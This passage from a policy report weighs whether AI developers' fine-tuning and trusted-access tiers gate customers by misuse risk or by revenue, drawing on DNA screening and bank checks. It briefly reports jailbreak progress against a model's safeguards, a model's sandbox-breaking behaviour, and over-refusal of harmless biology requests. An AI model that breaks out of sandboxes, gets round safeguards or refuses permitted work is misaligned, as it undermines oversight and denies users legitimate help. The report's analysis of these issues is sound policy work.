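| Microsoft: filters off or monitoring modified | Account team or eligible programme | Further requirements, details unpublished | Unpublished | Responsible AI; confidential data for modified monitoring |
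| Microsoft: fine-tuning GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | Existing customer, once the ordinary model retires | Safety test of each trained model, none for the customer | Unpublished | More time for existing projects |
| Microsoft: fine-tuning GPT-5 | Invitation or approval, basis unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Microsoft: Copilot Tuning, early 2026 | At least 5,000 Copilot licences | Unpublished | Cost of the licences | Unpublished |
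| Microsoft: Frontier Tuning preview | Project with Microsoft's engineers | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Microsoft: MAI licensed weights | Frontier Company engagement | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Anthropic's Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
| Amazon's Nova | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
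| Google's Gemini on Vertex AI | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |

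## What would a gate built on misuse risk ask?

A developer that wanted to keep out dangerous customers would begin with a harm it feared, such as a model helping someone make a virus more contagious. It would then look for evidence that distinguished the few customers likely to cause that harm from everyone else. Past payments would rarely be the best evidence. Researchers have published several designs for such access rules, and some developers' programmes in 2026 use similar criteria. DNA suppliers and banks have much more experience checking their customers.

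### Controls on the model and controls on the customer

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers keep their models on their own computers and control how customers use them. He distinguished controls in the software from controls in the procedure for getting access. A developer that didn't want anyone to use its language model for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, which is a software control. Or it could leave the model unchanged and turn away customers who planned to use it for diagnosis, which is a procedural control. The procedural control restricts other customers less, because a medical publisher, for example, can still get a model that knows some medicine.

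Fine-tuning makes procedural controls such as access tiers more important, because a customer who can retrain a model may be able to undo the controls built into the software. Shevlane therefore wanted separate controls on modification, and suggested that the developer vet each proposed change on safety and ethical grounds.

OpenAI was then planning to offer fine-tuning for GPT-3, an early language model, and already based its scrutiny of customers on how dangerous their intended use was. It treated keyword extraction as generally safe, banned spam, and judged sensitive uses such as social media posts case by case.

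### Permitted uses and permitted users

Google DeepMind has proposed dividing the review into a policy on uses and a policy on users. The developer first decides which uses justify access to a dangerous capability by weighing how attackers might exploit it against the benefits. The customer then submits a statement of intended use, much as scientists at many institutions must submit risky biological research to a review committee.

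The developer could assess users by asking for a government ID, searching press reports and lists of known terrorists, and reviewing their past requests. Reviewing past requests is most like a usage tier, since both rely on the account's history, but a usage tier is based only on spending. A customer with $180 of harmless requests has a better safety record than one who has spent $5,000 and repeatedly tried to get around the model's refusals.

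After admitting a customer, the developer would check whether the customer was using the model as stated. Warning signs include connections from sanctioned countries, much heavier use than the customer predicted, and a change in the account's ownership. For fine-tuning, the customer might have to give the dataset to the developer's team, which would run the training and test the result before handing it over. Large customers already got something like this under OpenAI's custom contracts, but here the developer would require it based on the project's danger, regardless of the customer's budget.

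Reviewers could still miss the disguised attacks and accidental damage described earlier, so testing the finished model is at least as important as reading the file.

The developer could also give everyone the same model and check a customer's permissions only when a request involved a dangerous capability, so most customers would never notice the gate.

### Tying permission to the content

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) develops this idea with the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but so does someone trying to build a virus that escapes the immune system. The wording doesn't show which of them is asking, and either could give a harmless reason for the question.

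Wybitul proposes that experts divide a field into categories of content and choose a credential for each. In his pathogen biology example, basic knowledge is open to everybody, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and viral surface proteins require a biosafety certification. When the model's answer falls into a restricted category, the system checks whether the customer has the right credential. If not, it can refuse and show the customer which verification to complete. If the classification is uncertain, the system can answer but keep fuller records and review the exchange.

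Such a refusal would be more useful than the one-word "Unmanaged" that Microsoft's customers reported, because the customer could do something about it.

An identity check costs less than $2 per user, and mainly deters people and leaves a trail for investigators. Certification costs far more, but many laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens need it anyway. Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. He got this number by searching for biological keywords in the topics of a million conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude. The figure is a fair guide to ordinary chat but not to fine-tuning, because a vaccine company might need verification for nearly everything it did.

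Nobody has tested the scheme, so its accuracy is unknown, but part of the case for it doesn't depend on accuracy. If a developer asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, a legitimate customer who doesn't provide them is no worse off than before. Similarly, a developer that lets nobody fine-tune its newest model could let verified customers do so without taking anything from the others, although the others might fall behind competitors who had passed verification. But adding checks to a service that is already open makes honest customers do more to keep the access they had.

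The amount of checking could also depend on how powerful the model is. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes this for AI that can find and exploit flaws in software. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to all but a few defenders. They would choose customers by how securely each could use the tools and how much other people depended on its security, not by how much it spent. One of the paper's schemes would give many independent security researchers monitored help with writing attack code.

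### How DNA suppliers check customers

Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem, because the same sequence may be useful for a vaccine or a weapon. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, industry leaders formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen orders and customers, keep records and report suspicious orders.

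The supplier first compares the order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA, according to *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* by Gammack, whose company supplies synthetic DNA. The content of the order triggers the closer review, so a university that buys sequences every week may never have to explain its orders unless one is worrying.

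Until recently this was mostly voluntary. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that will require scientists with federal life-science funding to buy DNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main terms. Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They must also check who is buying, report any flagged order, and keep records for at least eight years. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years.

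US health department guidance, in ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, also recommends that, after the sale, anyone who passes on a sequence of concern verify the recipient and record the transfer. A fine-tuning customer who let another company use its model would be making much the same kind of transfer.

The available evidence on accuracy concerns the software that checks sequences. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a 2025 study in which some AI-redesigned protein sequences got past the screening software in computer-based tests. The companies fixed the flaw before the study appeared. The study did not measure how often a supplier believes a false story about an institution or turns away an honest scientist. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a target for 90% of suppliers to identify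 dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030, with little cost or trouble for legitimate customers.

Gammack says screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue. A supplier that skips it may win the order. An attacker may not need such a supplier. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that someone could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different companies and join them (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The US policy also leaves out privately funded laboratories.

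The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make this sort of screening compulsory for all DNA manufacturers. Their support makes it somewhat harder for them to argue that checking orders and customers is impractical in their own business. However, a DNA supplier can compare an order with a database of known dangers. A developer has no comparable list of dangerous training files, so it would probably have to rely more on what it knew about the customer.

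### How banks check customers

American banks must form a "reasonable belief" that they know each customer's true identity. They collect proof of identity and check customers against lists of known or suspected terrorists. They look more closely at customers with ties to high-risk countries, and may ask who really owns a company, search the press for signs of crime and examine past transactions.

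After an account opens, banks must still monitor it for money laundering and report anomalies. They must also report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. When customers began splitting their transactions to stay below that amount, lawmakers made this a crime. A developer could similarly ban customers for spreading one fine-tuning project across several accounts to avoid review.

In this system, a large sum of money brings more scrutiny. In a usage tier, it brings more access.

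The accuracy of the banks' checks is hard to judge, because a bank often never learns whether a customer it reported was guilty, and the launderers it misses don't appear in its figures. Most honest customers face some paperwork and perhaps a delay, but banks have closed the accounts of small money-transfer firms and charities working in conflict zones, partly because checking them cost more than the accounts earned. A check on risk can therefore exclude small customers for a commercial reason.

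### The shared features

The designs and the two industries all begin with a named harm, because a reviewer can't tell which purposes are worrying without knowing what to prevent. They all use evidence of who the customer is and, at least in riskier cases, what the customer wants to do, with more evidence required for more dangerous requests. Someone then monitors what the customer does and can end the relationship.

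These features depend on one another. A stated purpose does little to prevent misuse unless someone later compares it with the actual use. The developer also needs to know the customer's identity, even if it doesn't predict misuse, because a banned customer could otherwise return under another name.

Access to a fine-tuned model is easier to withdraw than synthetic DNA. A DNA supplier can't recall an order it has posted, so it has to make the right decision before the sale. A developer that keeps the weights can turn off a customised model at any time, though it can't take back answers the customer already has. The developer could therefore admit some customers on trial with less evidence than a DNA supplier would need, if the early answers weren't themselves dangerous.

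Matching the scrutiny to the danger also keeps the cost down. Suppose a developer has 10,000 fine-tuning customers, an identity check costs $2 and a specialist review costs $750. Checking everyone's identity but sending only 100 customers to the specialist would cost $95,000, or $9.50 per customer. Sending everyone to the specialist as well would bring the total to $7.52 million. A developer that can reserve thorough vetting for a few customers has a much weaker excuse for excluding small customers because of the cost.

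### A vaccine laboratory applies

A hypothetical vaccine laboratory has eight employees and has spent $180 with a model developer. It wants to fine-tune a model on 2,000 examples from its own protocols so that new staff can ask the model about the laboratory's procedures. Most of the examples cover routine work such as preparing solutions and reading antibody tests. About 150 cover growing a virus and purifying its surface protein.

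If the developer requires $1,000 of past spending, it will refuse the laboratory. The laboratory can qualify by spending another $820 on anything, but the developer will learn nothing more about its work with viruses. Automated checks on the file may still catch a problem, but the spending rule doesn't make them more effective.

A developer using a risk rule would first name the harm, which here might be a model that helps somebody grow or alter a dangerous virus. The 1,850 routine examples have little to do with that harm, so the company's registration papers and one employee's ID might be enough for them. For the other 150, the developer would ask for the laboratory's biosafety certification, confirm it with the issuing authority, and ask why the model needed this material. A specialist would read those 150 examples to check whether any explained how to make the virus spread more easily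 or escape immunity. If the laboratory had no certification, the developer could still offer to train on the routine examples.

The developer would then test the finished model on dangerous virology, and on unrelated subjects in case the training had weakened its other safeguards. It would give access to named employees and look into any use that eight people were unlikely to need. The developer would review the case again if another company bought the laboratory.

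The specialist review might take five hours at $150 an hour, which gives the $750 used above. The developer would earn far less than that from such a small training job, but it could charge the laboratory the $750 without price discriminating.

Other invented applicants show where the two rules differ.

| Applicant | Rule requiring $1,000 of past spending | Rule based on misuse risk |
|---|---|---|
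| Vaccine laboratory, $180 spent, certified, virus protocols | Refuse | Admit after specialist review |
| Translation agency, $40 spent, examples of its house style | Refuse | Admit after identity check |
| Insurer, $400,000 spent, virus protocols, no laboratory | Admit | Refuse unless it has a convincing explanation |
| Drug company, $400,000 spent, certified, virus protocols | Admit | Admit after specialist review |
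| Anonymous customer, $20 spent, virus protocols | Refuse | Refuse |

The translation agency is probably the most common of these cases. Its project is harmless, and a developer worried about viruses has almost no reason to keep it out. Most of the legitimate customers in the earlier 100,000-applicant example would presumably resemble the agency more than the laboratory. Customers like the insurer would be very rare, but their requests should worry the developer, and the spending rule lets them through.

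### Objections to a risk-based gate

Wybitul's design assumes that credentials are hard to fake, but people sell accounts that have already passed identity checks, and thieves use the accounts of real companies. A biosafety certification would be harder to forge if the developer confirmed it with the issuer, but an employee of a certified laboratory could still misuse the model. Stolen accounts are a problem for a commercial criterion too.

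Vetting also takes more work and is more intrusive than a spending rule, which only requires the developer to read its own billing records. Under a spending rule, the developer doesn't need to store passports, and nobody has to look at the vaccine laboratory's protocols, which may be trade secrets. Wybitul warns that linking people's identities to their requests creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. A leak from a gate based on misuse risk could show an attacker which scientists work with dangerous viruses. Vetting creates work for customers too. Esvelt expects the American DNA policy to create a great deal of extra work for institutions' biosafety officers.

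Credentials can favour established institutions as much as spending requirements do. A large university has a biosafety officer to deal with the forms, while a startup may have to hire one. Some certifications don't exist in every country, and Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers who can't get them. In an example of managed access in *Asymmetry by Design*, small businesses are among those shut out, because they are less able to use the tools securely and fewer people depend on these businesses. Excluding them would support the weak version of the charge, even though the criteria have nothing to do with revenue. A high spending threshold or a requirement for an account team has the same problem, though a fifty-dollar threshold avoids it.

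A risk review also gives the developer more discretion. Shevlane raises the concern that developers with a commercial interest in selling AI can't be trusted to decide who gets which capabilities. A reviewer could cite weak safeguards to reject the vaccine laboratory even if the real reason was that its account was too small. A published spending threshold leaves less room for this, because customers can check whether they have reached it.

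But publishing every detail of a risk rule would help attackers. Monrad and colleagues want DNA suppliers to limit what they disclose so that an attacker can't easily tell which of them would let an order through. A developer could reasonably publish which documents it requires and its grounds for refusal, but keep secret what alerts its monitors. Someone outside the company would then have to check the unpublished part.

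Shevlane suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for access. One risk is regulatory capture, where an industry gains too much influence over its regulator. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists this among the challenges for DNA screening. The American policy assigns NIST to test suppliers and their software. 王 reports that Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money.

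## Do the trusted-access programmes of 2026 answer the charge?

In a trusted-access programme, a developer gives vetted customers a model that is more capable or less restricted than the one it sells to everyone. The developer has either tuned this model for them or released it with some safeguards turned off, and the customers don't train it themselves. The programmes still matter here because OpenAI and Anthropic have published much more about vetting customers for them than about choosing customers for fine-tuning.

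The programmes answer much of the charge. Most of the published criteria concern the customer's identity, work and security, and Anthropic prices its restricted model the same as the public version. But some customers' contracts let them skip a check, and large organisations will find the highest tiers easier to enter.

### OpenAI's programme for security work

Someone repairing a security flaw often needs attack code to test the repair, so a model that refuses to write attacks also hinders defenders. In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxes these refusals for people who verify their identity. OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in April, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Customers willing to undergo further verification could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4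 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to refuse less and to analyse software without its source code.

By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. When an ordinary customer asks for a working attack, GPT‑5.5 declines and offers safer help such as a scanner. A verified defender gets the attack code, but GPT‑5.5 declines if the defender then asks to use it on a live website. Only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber writes a tool for attacking live targets, which it tries out on a test server.

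OpenAI first offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. It said the model was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, not much more capable, and recommended the middle tier to most security teams. That advice does not fit well with an attempt to move customers into the most exclusive tier.

The published rules mostly concern risk. Individuals can apply through ChatGPT, according to TestingCatalog, and OpenAI checks their identity automatically. Enterprises now apply through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company requires identification and a professional use case, and asks whether the work is for a government. OpenAI doesn't expect these measures to stop all misuse. The range of models has also grown, as a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* mentions a newer GPT-6 Cyber.

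Since June, individuals who use the most permissive models have had to protect their accounts against phishing, while organisations can instead attest that their login systems do so. This makes stolen accounts less of a problem. OpenAI also warned that it might limit access for customers whose use it can't see, such as those whose data it has agreed not to store. Microsoft, by contrast, let managed customers apply for less monitoring.

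OpenAI sets no spending threshold in these rules, but it doesn't explain how it chose the companies it works with most closely, which include Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk. They are sensible choices, because their products protect many other businesses, but they are also attractive customers.

Some help goes to people with little money. OpenAI has a $10 million cybersecurity grant programme, and it said in April that its free security scanning had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects. Selected maintainers of critical projects can also get credits and conditional access to Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for finding and fixing flaws.

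### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI's programme for biologists has a clearer commercial criterion. In April, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life-science research, for qualified customers in the United States (Tarre, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI’s GPT-Rosalind* describes these customers as vetted enterprises and names Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher among the first partners. Applicants had to show that they did legitimate health research and had strong governance and security. In June, OpenAI opened the preview to eligible organisations worldwide (Tarre, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026).

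Under the current rules in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a company needs an Enterprise or Business agreement, which is a commercial criterion, before it can request access. To get access, it must also verify itself and describe its research and intended use, which are risk criteria.

OpenAI uses the application to decide which of two tiers the organisation may enter. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and uses an older model with its own safeguards and closer monitoring. The Research tier is for frontier biology and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Discovery customers must pass another review to move to Research.

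More trusted customers therefore get less monitoring, as they do at Microsoft, but OpenAI decides this after looking at their research. OpenAI also appears to charge both tiers the same rates for models based on GPT-5.5. If it had created the tiers to earn more from pharmaceutical companies, it would have had reason to charge more for the Research tier.

The eight-person vaccine laboratory from the earlier example could apply if it signed a Business agreement, and OpenAI lists no minimum past spend. The laboratory might be able to connect its protocols to the model, but that would not train the model on them.

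Laboratories at American universities have a separate route that gives them free seats but no API access. A laboratory at a Portuguese university would presumably need a commercial agreement. OpenAI doesn't describe a route for a lone researcher, but it pays for some trusted developers of biodefence tools to use the model through its Rosalind Biodefense programme.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose the first organisations to receive Mythos Preview. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access in April to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare.

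Anthropic said that a successful attack on each new partner's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most of them.

This criterion measures how much good a customer could do with the model, not how much the customer spends or how likely it is to abuse the model. The security requirements that each new partner had to meet before getting access address misuse risk. The criterion will still tend to select large companies, because they own much of the code that 100 million people rely on, but a nonprofit with almost no budget could qualify if enough people used its software.

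Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Split equally among the first 50 or so partners, the full amount would have come to about $2 million each. Giving Apple and JPMorganChase free use of a model is the opposite of charging rich customers more. It may still have helped sales, since a company that builds its security work around a free model may well keep using it once it has to pay.

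Open-source maintainers could apply through another programme, and Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In August it added a $35 million fund of credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

Access probably depended on more than the written criterion. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A bank with existing contacts there would have been better placed to lobby than a three-person consultancy, even if Anthropic never looked at what either spent.

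### Applying for Mythos

Until October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covered only its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. The programme was free and open to applications, though Anthropic told customers with sales-managed accounts to contact their sales representative. On 6 October, Anthropic added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers. The table shows the main rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

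| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Plan needed | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, confirming flaws, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | Any paid plan | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to find weaknesses | Organisations | Enterprise or API | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
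| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Enterprise or API | 25 | None |

The plan requirement is less commercial than it looks. A two-person firm can open an API account and set up billing without negotiating a contract. Excluding the Team plan may also have a practical purpose, since that plan gives every user access at once and a company couldn't restrict the more dangerous functions to its testers.

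A testing firm can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access by showing an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software flaws. A smaller firm with neither can apply if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and supplies a recent test report, statement of work or client reference. These rules are a real attempt to let small firms show that they do legitimate work. Even a one-person firm could apply with a CVE credit, which takes more skill than money to earn.

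An independent researcher can get Defense Access with a photo ID, possibly a selfie, and a description of the work. But researchers who apply as individuals can't enter a higher tier, however many flaws they have found. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and network controls. These requirements are based on risk, but a large company probably meets them already, while a startup may have to pay to meet them.

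Anthropic is fairly open about refusals too. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists grounds for refusal such as work outside the programme's defensive purpose, an identity it can't confirm, and customers that are mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. It doesn't mention spending. Applicants can reapply after seven days with better evidence.

The commercial elements appear in the exceptions. Anthropic and the US government review each new application for Specialized Access in depth, and Anthropic says that running critical infrastructure isn't enough by itself to qualify. Members of Project Glasswing don't need a new approval to use current models in that tier. They went through an earlier selection, but a similar company that applies now faces a harder test.

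Anthropic also requires data retention so that it can monitor for misuse, but customers with an existing exemption for Fable or Mythos models can join without it. On Amazon Bedrock, only customers with an exemption can currently join, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of safety warnings. Anthropic tells other Bedrock customers to ask their account team about an exemption but doesn't say who qualifies. This arrangement is quite similar to Microsoft's modified monitoring and has the same weakness.

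The clearest commercial route is Anthropic's own security product, Claude Security. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 there without joining the verification programme. For them, the type of plan replaces the identity and purpose checks. The product scans code for flaws and tracks repairs, so it probably allows less harm than direct use of the model, but that is a reason to relax the checks for anyone who uses it, whatever their plan.

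### One model at one price

Mythos and Fable are the best available test of whether Anthropic uses restrictions to charge more. Fable is the version it sells to everyone. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes the company describing the two 5.1 versions as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Mythos customers therefore get fewer refusals from an equally capable model.

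The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens, for input and then output.

| Launch in 2026 | Public version | Restricted version | Who could use the restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | None | Mythos Preview, $25 / $125 after the credits | About 50 organisations, and some 150 more from June |
| June | Fable 5, $10 / $50 | Mythos 5, $10 / $50 | Members of Project Glasswing at first |
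| September | Fable 5.1, $10 / $50 | Mythos 5.1, probably the same | Certain US organisations, then successful applicants from October |
| November | Fable 5.2, $8 / $40 | Mythos 5.2, $8 / $40 | Successful applicants, and Enterprise customers through Claude Security |

The June prices come from Anthropic, and the November prices from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The September price of Fable 5.1 comes from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Mythos 5.1 probably cost the same, because it followed the same usage rules on the Pro and Max subscriptions and Anthropic charged the same for Fable and Mythos before and after September. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 at launch to certain American organisations in its trusted-access programmes.

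Under simple price discrimination, Anthropic would charge vetted security companies more. They would presumably pay extra for a model that doesn't refuse their work, and the vetting has already identified them. Anthropic forgoes that money by charging them the same price as ordinary customers. Because vetting costs money, the ratio of price to cost is probably slightly lower for Mythos than for Fable. On Stigler's definition, which compares these ratios, any discrimination would be against the ordinary customer.

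Anthropic does charge twice as much for a fast mode, available for both 5.2 versions, that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly. This resembles Shapiro and Varian's example of immediate and delayed information. Whether it is price discrimination depends on what the extra speed costs Anthropic, but it shows that the company is willing to openly charge more for a version of a model without a safety reason.

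Even with equal list prices, large accounts may pay less for Mythos, because customers with committed contracts can get their agreed discount when they buy it through a cloud marketplace. Equal prices also don't rule out favouritism in admissions. A developer could charge everyone the list price but let its biggest customers in first to win or keep their other business.

Fable could also be a damaged good, since Anthropic adds safeguards that make the same model less useful to some customers. When Fable 5 detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Anthropic's early data, this didn't happen in more than 95% of sessions. The damage therefore falls mainly on security and biology users. A seller hoping to push customers into a pricier version would target these users, but there is no pricier version for them to buy, since Mythos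 costs the same.

Anthropic has also been reducing the damage from blocked requests. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. These are the company's own figures. If they are right, fewer customers now have a reason to apply for Mythos, which is some evidence that Anthropic isn't trying to keep the two markets apart.

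### Commercial readings and evidence of danger

Axios calls the developers "kingmakers" because security companies, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also need access to models. The developers compete with some of these companies. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Security, but doesn't yet accept applications from companies that want to build a product in which customers give Mythos their own instructions. It has a decent safety reason for this, since it couldn't easily tell who those customers were. It does accept applications for more limited defensive products and for services in which the applicant's own staff use the model. Still, a security startup could reasonably complain that its supplier is also a rival and decides what the startup may sell.

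Critics also point to scarce computing capacity. Anthropic cited capacity when it launched Fable 5 in June. Customers who paid by use had full access immediately, but subscribers were to lose their included access after two weeks and then have to buy credits. Because Anthropic was open about that constraint and rationed by payment, the rules for Mythos are less likely to be a hidden capacity limit. Capacity could still have played a part in the April preview, before any public version existed.

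Protection against distillation has been a weaker explanation for restricting Mythos since June. A rival can try to copy the model's general abilities through Fable, which anyone can buy, so keeping the rival out of Mythos protects little beyond the answers on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic trained classifiers to detect attempts to copy Fable, and these classifiers may protect its business as much as the public.

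There is good evidence that those answers are dangerous. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers have fixed both, so the evidence doesn't depend only on Anthropic's word. By June, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the results of the previous version. He works closely with Anthropic, but Mozilla can check for itself whether a bug in Firefox is real.

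Outside security bodies were also worried. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP concluded that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm organisations in the near term by exploiting flaws faster than defenders could fix them.

The danger isn't unique to Mythos. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards turned off. Much therefore depends on the safeguards, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found reason to doubt those on Fable 5. In a brief initial test, the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safeguards. An external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours.

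The institute tested the strength of Fable's safeguards, not the harm the model could do without them. But its result supports vetting, because if skilled testers can make progress against the safeguards, selling the same model without them to anyone who pays would be even riskier. Anthropic published the finding itself, although it reflected badly on a product the company was launching that day.

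The timing of that launch gives critics a better argument. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that general release of Mythos-level abilities would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other company had yet developed. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and said its safeguards were now robust enough. A critic could infer from so short a gap that the company had exaggerated the obstacle or relaxed its standard to win sales. It may instead have been finishing tests on work that it said had taken months. The first version blocked most requests about biology and chemistry, including many harmless ones, which somewhat supports this explanation. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests passed to it.

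The US government also shaped some 2026 releases, so not every restriction was the developer's choice. It made requests and issued a directive suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and one researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) described a "backdoor licensing regime".

Anthropic gave up revenue in the spring by keeping the model from nearly all its customers for nine weeks, even though it was far better than the company's other models at finding flaws. It also offered credits to those with access. This counts against a purely commercial motive, but less than it first seems to, because if computing capacity was short, Anthropic could use the same machines to sell its older models. The credits and publicity may also have brought in later business.

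Since June the restriction has probably cost Anthropic much less, because it can sell Fable at the same price per token to a customer it refuses for Mythos. It loses money mainly when the refusals drive a security or biology customer to a competitor. It also doesn't charge the customers it admits more, so the most plausible commercial gain is the goodwill of large accounts that get access early or with fewer checks.

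## Which observations would tell safety gating from price discrimination?

A developer may favour large customers for the sake of either safety or revenue, so the best evidence is how it treats customers who are rich but risky, or poor but safe. An outsider can look for this evidence by asking seven questions. The answers are mostly evidence of the criterion a developer uses, though some are also weak evidence of its motive.

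| Question | If the developer selects by misuse risk | If it selects by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Can money replace a failed risk check? | No | Yes, openly or as a quiet exception |
| Can a low-risk customer with little money get in? | Yes, after suitable checks | Only if serving that customer pays |
| Does strictness rise with dangerous capability? | Yes, even for a cheap model | It rises with what large customers will pay |
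| When do the rules loosen? | After tests or better safeguards | After a rival's launch |
| Is the same model gated alike through every seller? | Yes, or each seller has an equivalent check | Only as far as needed to protect prices |
| Does monitoring continue for large customers? | Yes | They can negotiate their way out |
| Are large customers ever cut off? | Yes, for serious misuse | Rarely, unless they become rivals |

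### Money in place of a check

For a time, OpenAI seems to have let customers reach a new model by either spending money or proving who they were. When it released its o3 reasoning model in April 2025, a post in the forum thread *Announcement* (2025) said that customers on usage tiers 1 to 3 would have to verify their organisation, while those on tiers 4 and 5 would not. A user in the thread *03 api access generates a 404 (Not Found) error* quoted much the same rule from OpenAI's help page. If tier 4 still required the $250 that users had reported in 2024, a customer could pay that amount instead of showing a passport.

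The exemption had limits. In *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?*, a customer on the highest tier reported that an ordinary request to o3 worked, but OpenAI's system rejected a request to stream the answer (send it piece by piece as the model produces it) until the organisation had verified. The announcement's author later marked the exemption as outdated and incorrect. By late 2026, OpenAI was telling customers that nobody could manually override a verification result. If the company keeps to that, an account manager can't reverse a large customer's failed verification.

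If a customer failed a check on tier 2, spent more and then got in on tier 4, that would be stronger evidence of price discrimination than letting high spenders skip the check. A developer may waive a check because it already has the information, for instance from a signed contract and company papers, but it learns much less from card payments of $250.

### Safe customers with little money

Individuals can join Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work. *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* lists their plan, account security, hardware security keys and identity verification as things to check. OpenAI gave individual members until 1 September 2026 to set up a physical security key, which helps prove the right person is logging in. A freelance researcher can afford one, so Daybreak does better on this question than a rule that requires an account team.

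Approvals are better evidence than eligibility rules, because a route to access can exist in the rules even if few people get through it. OpenAI apologised to some Daybreak users for an error that had disrupted their access. It told the users it had emailed that they should reapply under the current rules, but didn't promise to restore their access. An auditor would want to know whether small and large customers got their access back equally often.

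A developer can also fail this test for an innocent reason, because vetting a small customer may cost more than the account earns. If the developer refuses a safe startup that has offered to pay the full cost of vetting and support, that cost does not explain the refusal.

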